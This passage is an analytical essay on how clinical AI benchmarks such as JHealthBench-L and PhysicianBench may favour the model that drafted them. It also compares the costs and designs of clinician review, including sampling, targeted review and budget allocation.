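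Some of the additions were still mistakes. Hisada and colleagues trace about 18 of the criteria flagged in review to the localization drafts, including overlong ones that had added requirements. Five criteria only looked localized; one named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the relevant service. A specialist had passed all five before the independent reviewers caught them. The two reviewers rarely flagged the same criterion, so they may have missed others.

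None of this shows whether the finished benchmark favours GPT models. GPT-5.5 wasn't among the 18 models in the main comparison, but three other OpenAI models were. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.077 higher on the localized version than on the plain translation, GPT-6-Luna 0.045 higher and gpt-oss-120b 0.015 higher. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.078 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the highest score overall, gained 0.071. Localization therefore gave OpenAI's models no visible advantage over Anthropic's. However, GPT-5.5 wrote both versions, so any advantage that both gave OpenAI's models would not show up in this comparison.

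### How longer criteria can reward exhaustive answers

Under the grading instructions for JHealthBench-L, a response meets a criterion only if it meets every part of it, apart from lists of examples. Each added requirement therefore hurts a concise answer more than an exhaustive one. Suppose an exhaustive agent mentions any given element 90% of the time and a concise one 70% of the time. The gap between them is 20 points on a criterion with one element. If the criterion requires three elements, the exhaustive agent meets it 0.9³ = 73% of the time and the concise one 0.7³ = 34%, a gap of 39 points.

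Extra conditions have the opposite effect on criteria that subtract points. They make the penalty easier to avoid, because a response loses points only if it meets every condition.

A comparison of two Japanese models suggests that shorter answers score lower on completeness. The median response from LLM-jp 4.1 8B was 1,060 characters, against 4,434 for the reasoning version of its predecessor. The newer model met 24.6 percentage points fewer of the completeness criteria, and Hisada and colleagues consider brevity the more plausible reason. Localization raised the older model's completeness score by 0.06 and lowered the newer one's by 0.02. These changes are consistent with longer answers doing better on longer criteria, but they are small, and the two models differ in more than response length.

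A reward for exhaustive answers becomes self-bias only if the drafting model writes more exhaustive answers than its competitors, or tends to list the same elements it put into the rubric. Some of the reward may be deserved. The hydrocortisone patient needs to know what to do during a fever, so an agent that leaves this out to save space has given worse advice. The clinician reviewing a rubric has to separate elements like this one from those that are merely good to have.

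### Could PhysicianBench favour its drafting model?

Liu and colleagues don't name the models that drafted and revised the tasks, or the one that grades the reasoning and the documents. They say they rewrote clinical notes with SecureGPT, a Stanford service that runs several language models, but they don't say which model they used.

The 12 models tested come from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of these developers may well have supplied the drafting model, but outsiders can't check. GPT-5.5, which came first with 46%, came out in April 2026, only a month before the benchmark, so it probably didn't draft tasks that then went through several rounds of review. An earlier OpenAI model could have drafted them.

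Several features of the benchmark limit the risk. Primary care doctors asked the original questions and specialists answered them, so the cases didn't come from the drafting model. When code checks the record for a cardiology referral, an agent doesn't score higher for phrasing its plan the way the drafting model would. But code can't remove bias in the choice of required actions. If the drafting model added a referral that the specialist never advised, the script would require it of every agent.

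The rewritten notes are a smaller concern. The results for English source texts suggest that models read English written by other models about as well as their own. But nobody has tested this on long medical records, and a model might more easily find the word "secondary" in a telephone note that a related model had rewritten.

The rubrics are the main worry. On average, clinical reasoning and documentation account for 69% of the failed checkpoints, and language models do most of the grading in those two areas. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 because it quoted the record more faithfully and more reliably listed everything the rubric required, not because it had better clinical knowledge. This may reflect real thoroughness, which would benefit a patient. But an advantage from the rubric's authorship would produce the same pattern, and the published results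 aren't enough to separate the two.

Because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, a slight advantage on each checkpoint becomes a larger advantage on the whole task. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passes each one 87% of the time would complete about 39% of tasks if the checkpoints were independent. At 89%, it would complete about 46%. These estimates are rough because failures in a real task tend to occur together. Still, a gain of two percentage points per checkpoint could move an agent up several places on the leaderboard.

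Naming the models would take no extra work and would let readers treat results for models from the same developer with more caution. A project can also choose a grader from a different developer than the drafting model, as Hisada and colleagues did. Their main grader was a Qwen model, so they planned in advance to also report the Qwen models' ranks under a second grader. Having another model paraphrase the drafts is less attractive because the paraphraser may introduce its own bias, as Xu and colleagues point out.

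### The missing experiment

A crossed experiment could measure self-bias directly. Two models, A and B, would each draft and revise tasks from the same 100 consultations. Clinicians would review both sets under the same rules without knowing which model had written which, and a third model would do the grading. Both A and B would then attempt both sets. Here is an invented result:

| Share of tasks completed | A's tasks | B's tasks |
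|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 38% |
| Model B | 36% | 41% |

The quantity to calculate is the interaction, which is how much more A gains than B from moving to A's tasks:

(45 − 38) − (36 − 41) = 7 + 5 = 12 points.

If A were simply the better model, it would do better on both sets of tasks, and if A's tasks were simply easier, both models would do better on them. Either effect would cancel out in the interaction, which therefore separates bias from differences in model quality and task difficulty. The interaction is the sum of the two models' advantages on their own tasks, so 12 points means an average of six each.

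The drawback is that 100 tasks per set give an imprecise estimate. With a pass rate near 40%, each of the four percentages has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. The interaction combines all four, so its standard error is 4.9 × √4, or about 10 points. The 95% range around the invented result would run from about −7 to 31. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 27 points, but it would need more than 500 tasks per set to have the same chance of detecting one of 12 points.

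These figures hold only if the four results are unrelated, but the two sets come from the same consultations. A hard case tends to be hard for both models in both versions, and comparing the results case by case removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the correlation between the four results were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 7 points. Running each agent several times would reduce it further. Even so, the experiment could easily miss a bias of two or three points per model, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

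A narrower version would be more precise and much cheaper to run. It would keep the instruction and the patient record the same and use two versions of only the reference solution and the rubrics. The researchers could then grade each saved run twice, once with each version, which removes chance differences between runs. If switching rubrics changed the verdict on 15% of tasks for each agent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 5.5 points. This version can't detect bias from the wording of the instruction or the notes, but it tests the rubrics, where the risk is greatest. The researchers could also have A and B regrade the same runs to see how much bias a grader adds when it shares a developer with the agent.

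Neither version can show which model has the advantage, because A's tasks may also be easier or harder than B's. An interaction of 12 points could mean an advantage of six points for each model, or 12 for A and none for B. Testing several models from other developers on both sets would give an estimate of the difference in difficulty. If those models scored the same on both sets, the invented result would suggest that both A and B do better on their own tasks. Because both sets start from the same consultations, the experiment can't measure bias in the choice of cases. Measuring that would require letting each model select its own cases from the full pool of 185.

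## What the review costs and where clinician time is best spent

Second reviewers, specialists and planted errors would all make a benchmark more trustworthy, but they all take clinicians' time. The most useful measure for comparing them is the cost per accepted task:

cost per accepted task = (clinicians' fees + interface + computing) ÷ number of tasks that enter the benchmark.

Clinician fees cover the first review, the approval rounds, any second reviewers, adjudication, and time spent on drafts that the project later excludes. The accounts of PhysicianBench and JHealthBench-L each leave out several of these costs.

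| Part of the cost | PhysicianBench | JHealthBench-L |
|---|---|---|
| First review | About 20 minutes per session | 30 minutes planned per case |
| Approval rounds | At least two review rounds on average, including the first review or not | None, because physicians edited the text themselves |
| Second reviewers | None described | Two, with 15 minutes planned for each |
| Adjudication | None described | A meta-review, hours not given |
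| Exclusions | 85 of 185 candidates, time not given | One of 80 reviewed cases |
| Interface | A purpose-built web application, cost not given | Excel workbooks |
| Computing | Not given | About $60 in fees for testing models, drafting not given |

Building a review interface can take as much time as the review itself if the benchmark is small. If a programmer spent 80 hours on the interface, that would add 48 minutes per task for a benchmark of 100 tasks, or about five minutes per task for one of 1,000.

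### Hours per task

If every PhysicianBench task took two full 20-minute sessions, the 100 tasks took about 67 hours. That is about six minutes for each of the 670 checkpoints, including the time to read the instruction, the solution and the patient's record.

The true total could be lower or higher than 67 hours. Approving a few edits may take only five minutes, which would bring the total down to 42 hours. But if clinicians also spent one session on each of the 85 excluded candidates, the total would rise to 95 hours, or 57 minutes per accepted task. Liu and colleagues also report "at least" two rounds, so some tasks may have taken many more sessions.

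For JHealthBench-L, Hisada and colleagues budgeted 60 minutes per case, or 80 hours for 80 cases. That is just under five minutes for each of the 1,022 final criteria. They don't report how long the physicians actually took. The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total, roughly 11,000 yen per case or 840 yen per criterion.

The plan gave each independent reviewer only 15 minutes to read a conversation, check about 13 criteria, and judge whether an AI response met each one. That left just over a minute per criterion for both checking and judging. If the reviewers kept to the plan, haste may be one reason they rarely flagged the same criteria.

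The physicians' fees come to about $5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar, nearly a hundred times the $60 that Hisada and colleagues list in fees to commercial AI providers. The $60 was made up of $16.3 for generating models' answers, $28.7 for a second automated grader and $15.0 for comparing candidate graders. The researchers also used their own processors for 6.9 hours to generate answers and 42.9 hours to grade them. All this computing was for testing models on the benchmark. The researchers list no cost for drafting, although GPT-5.5 drafted 300 cases, including 220 that no physician reviewed.

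The cost per rubric depends heavily on which rubrics are counted. In Shah and colleagues' study, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and validating rubrics for clinical notes. That is 9.5 minutes for each of the 5,797 rubrics created. For each of the 3,108 accepted, it is 17.7 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, which is the figure they report. Only 1,646 rubrics entered the final benchmark, which raises the time to 33.5 minutes per rubric used, or about $56.

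A rubric written by a clinician cost $29.50. The model wrote one for about two cents, but nobody validated the model's rubrics one by one. If a clinician paid at the same rate spent ten minutes checking each, the cost would rise to almost $17 per rubric. At 20 minutes it would be $33, more than having a clinician write it. Once a clinician reviews every draft, the saving depends almost entirely on how much faster reviewing is than writing.

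### Does a model's draft save time?

The best figures on how long it takes to write tasks from scratch come from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with a reference answer and 30 yes-or-no criteria. A physician took about 8 hours to write an easy case, 12 for one of medium difficulty and 16 for a hard one. Independent quality control took another two to four hours.

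Given the number of cases at each level, this adds up to between 35,000 and 40,000 hours, or about half an hour per criterion. That is five or six times the figures for PhysicianBench and JHealthBench-L.

However, the hours are hard to reconcile with the cost. Zheng and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 1.6 million yuan for construction, or 640 yuan per case. Dividing that by the hours gives only 40–46 yuan an hour, or about six dollars. This seems very low for hospital physicians, so either the hours are too high or the fees covered only part of the work.

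The comparison also favours model drafting because it leaves out earlier work by physicians. A specialist had already answered each PhysicianBench case, and physicians had already written the HealthBench criteria that JHealthBench-L adapts. ClinConsensus required its case writers to produce the scenario as well as the answer, though they could reuse some criteria, and only about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case.

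No controlled comparison shows how much clinician time a model's draft saves. Shah and colleagues let clinicians choose between starting from an empty rubric and a pre-filled one, but they don't give separate times for the two. Even separate times would be hard to interpret, since clinicians may have chosen the pre-filled rubric for easier cases.

A proper test would randomly assign the same consultations to clinicians who write the task themselves and clinicians who review an AI draft. Specialists who didn't know which method had produced each task would then count the remaining errors. Without that count, a review that was fast because it was careless would look like a saving. The saving could also be small, since the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment took longer when they saw a model's suggestions.

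### Full review

In a full review, a clinician reads every task. Only this arrangement gives clinicians a chance to correct every faulty task, but the time it takes them grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Errors still get through when the assigned reviewer overlooks them or doesn't know enough to recognize them.

Hisada and colleagues tested whether a model could identify cases that needed less attention. Before the review, GPT-5.5 rated each case as usable in translation, in need of minor edits or in need of major ones. Its rating of the rubric matched the first physician's in 33 of 79 cases. Two physicians agreed with each other in only 43 of 80, so physicians also often disagreed about how much work a case needed. The team concluded that the model's ratings couldn't predict which cases needed work, and physicians reviewed every case in full.

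For a benchmark of 100 long and very different tasks, full review is feasible and I would not replace it. Checking fewer tasks makes more sense with thousands of short items that follow the same few rules.

### Review of a sample

In ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author looked at every case, but the depth of review varied. In the group that produced about 1,800 of the cases, senior physicians closely audited between 10% and 30% of each author's work, depending on its quality. A smaller group had the content of about 80% of its cases reviewed. Senior clinicians later audited a random fifth of the cases that remained after an initial screening.

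Auditing a random sample can measure the error rate but fixes few of the faulty cases. Suppose 250 of 2,500 cases are faulty and clinicians audit a random 500. Even if they catch every fault in that sample, they will fix only about 50 cases. About 200 faulty cases will remain in the benchmark, so the error rate will fall only from 10% to about 8%.

The project therefore needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. For example, it could review every case if more than 5% of the sample is faulty.

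Auditing weaker authors more heavily finds more faults per hour, but pooling the results then overstates the overall fault rate. Suppose two authors each write 100 cases, and 30% of the first author's cases and 10% of the second's are faulty. If clinicians audit 30 cases from the first author and ten from the second, they would expect to find ten faults in 40 cases, or 25%, although the true rate is 20%. They can correct this by calculating each author's rate separately and weighting it by the number of cases that author wrote.

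### Review where machine answers disagree

Targeted review sends clinicians to the items most likely to be wrong. The MedCalc-Bench audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, assumes that computing time is easier to expand than physicians' time. It therefore gave physicians only items whose original and recomputed labels disagreed.

This works well when answers are numbers, because software can compare them. Two treatment plans will nearly always differ in wording, so software that compared the full text would flag almost every task and save no time. A project like PhysicianBench would first have to reduce each plan to a list of actions, doses and referrals.

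The more serious weakness is that machine answers can agree because they share the same error, as when every run of one model makes the same mistake in applying a scoring rule. Using models from different developers should help, but these models are trained on much of the same medical literature, including outdated guidelines. If three models all leave out the advice about extra hydrocortisone during a fever, their answers agree and no clinician sees the task.

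A confidence threshold has the same weakness. With the threshold Mantravadi and colleagues plan for ART, any mistake a model makes with confidence above 0.6 would go straight into the benchmark.

### Why targeted review needs a random sample

A project that reviews only disagreements can't estimate its overall error rate, however many it reviews. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 reference answers, and machine answers disagree with 250 of them. Clinicians check 50 of the 250 and find that 40 are wrong, which suggests about 200 errors among the disagreements. They haven't checked any of the other 750, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if those are all correct, to about 95%, if they are all wrong.

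Now suppose the clinicians also check 100 of the 750 at random and find six errors. That suggests about 45 errors in the whole group:

(250 × 40/50) + (750 × 6/100) = 200 + 45 = 245 errors, or 24.5%.

Almost a fifth of the errors are in answers that the targeted review would not have reached. The estimate is rough, because six errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%, but that range is far narrower than zero to 100%.

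The MedCalc-Bench audit had no such sample. Its physicians checked none of the 761 items it hadn't flagged, because answering them all would have taken at least ten times the physician time available. The audit's upper limit of 9.3% on the new labels' average error therefore depends on the assumption that the original labels were right on all 761. If the two sets of labels share mistakes, the true error is higher.

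A small random sample would have been enough to test this assumption. Physicians could have answered 60 of the 601 items on which the two labels agreed, and 30 of the 160 items without a new label, where errors are probably more common. If they had found no errors in the 60, then probably no more than about 5% of the agreed labels were wrong.

The random and disputed items should be mixed together, with no mark to tell them apart. Clinicians will probably look harder for mistakes in items they know the machines disagreed on, and may not look hard enough at the others.

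### An illustrative budget of 60 hours

Suppose a project like PhysicianBench has finished reviewing 100 tasks and can pay for 60 more hours of clinician time. It could have the same clinicians reread their tasks, have a second clinician review each task blind, or add more tasks. The numbers below are invented except the 20-minute session.

Each finished task still has three defects. The first reviewer could have noticed two of them but lacks the specialist knowledge to recognise the third. The second clinician specialises in the task's field and can recognise all three. A reader finds half of the defects they can recognise, and the revising agent fixes those without adding new ones. Sixty hours gives 36 minutes per finished task, enough for a 20-minute reading and 16 minutes to settle the resulting edits. A new task takes two sessions, or 40 minutes, so the same 60 hours would instead be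 enough for 90 new tasks if none of the drafts has to be dropped.

| Use of the 60 hours | Tasks | Defects left per task | Margin of error on a score near 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.0 | ±10 points |
| Another round with the same reviewer | 100 | 2.0 | ±10 points |
| A second, blind reviewer | 100 | 1.5 | ±10 points |
| More tasks | 190 | 3.0 | ±7 points |

The margin of error accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, but not for defects in those tasks, and adding tasks with the same defects won't make a biased score less biased. The extra precision is also modest. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7% of PhysicianBench tasks and Opus 4.7 29.3%, and 190 tasks would almost certainly still be too few to distinguish their scores.

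The second reviewer removes the most defects, but only because they have specialist knowledge. Another internist, who also couldn't recognise the third defect, would remove one defect per task, the same as the original reviewer. In practice, the new internist would probably do somewhat better than the original reviewer, because people tend to overlook the same things when they reread.

Specialists may also charge more. If their fee were 50% higher, the same money would pay for only 40 hours, enough for 67 tasks. They would then remove about 100 defects, the same number as a second reading by the original clinicians. I would still choose the specialists, because their comments would also show what kinds of defect the first reviews had missed.

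The project could use its 60 hours in stages, starting with a blind specialist review of 30 randomly chosen tasks, which would take 18 hours. If the specialists find many new defects, the project could use the remaining 42 hours to review the other 70 tasks in the same way. If they find almost none, it could use those hours for 63 new tasks instead.
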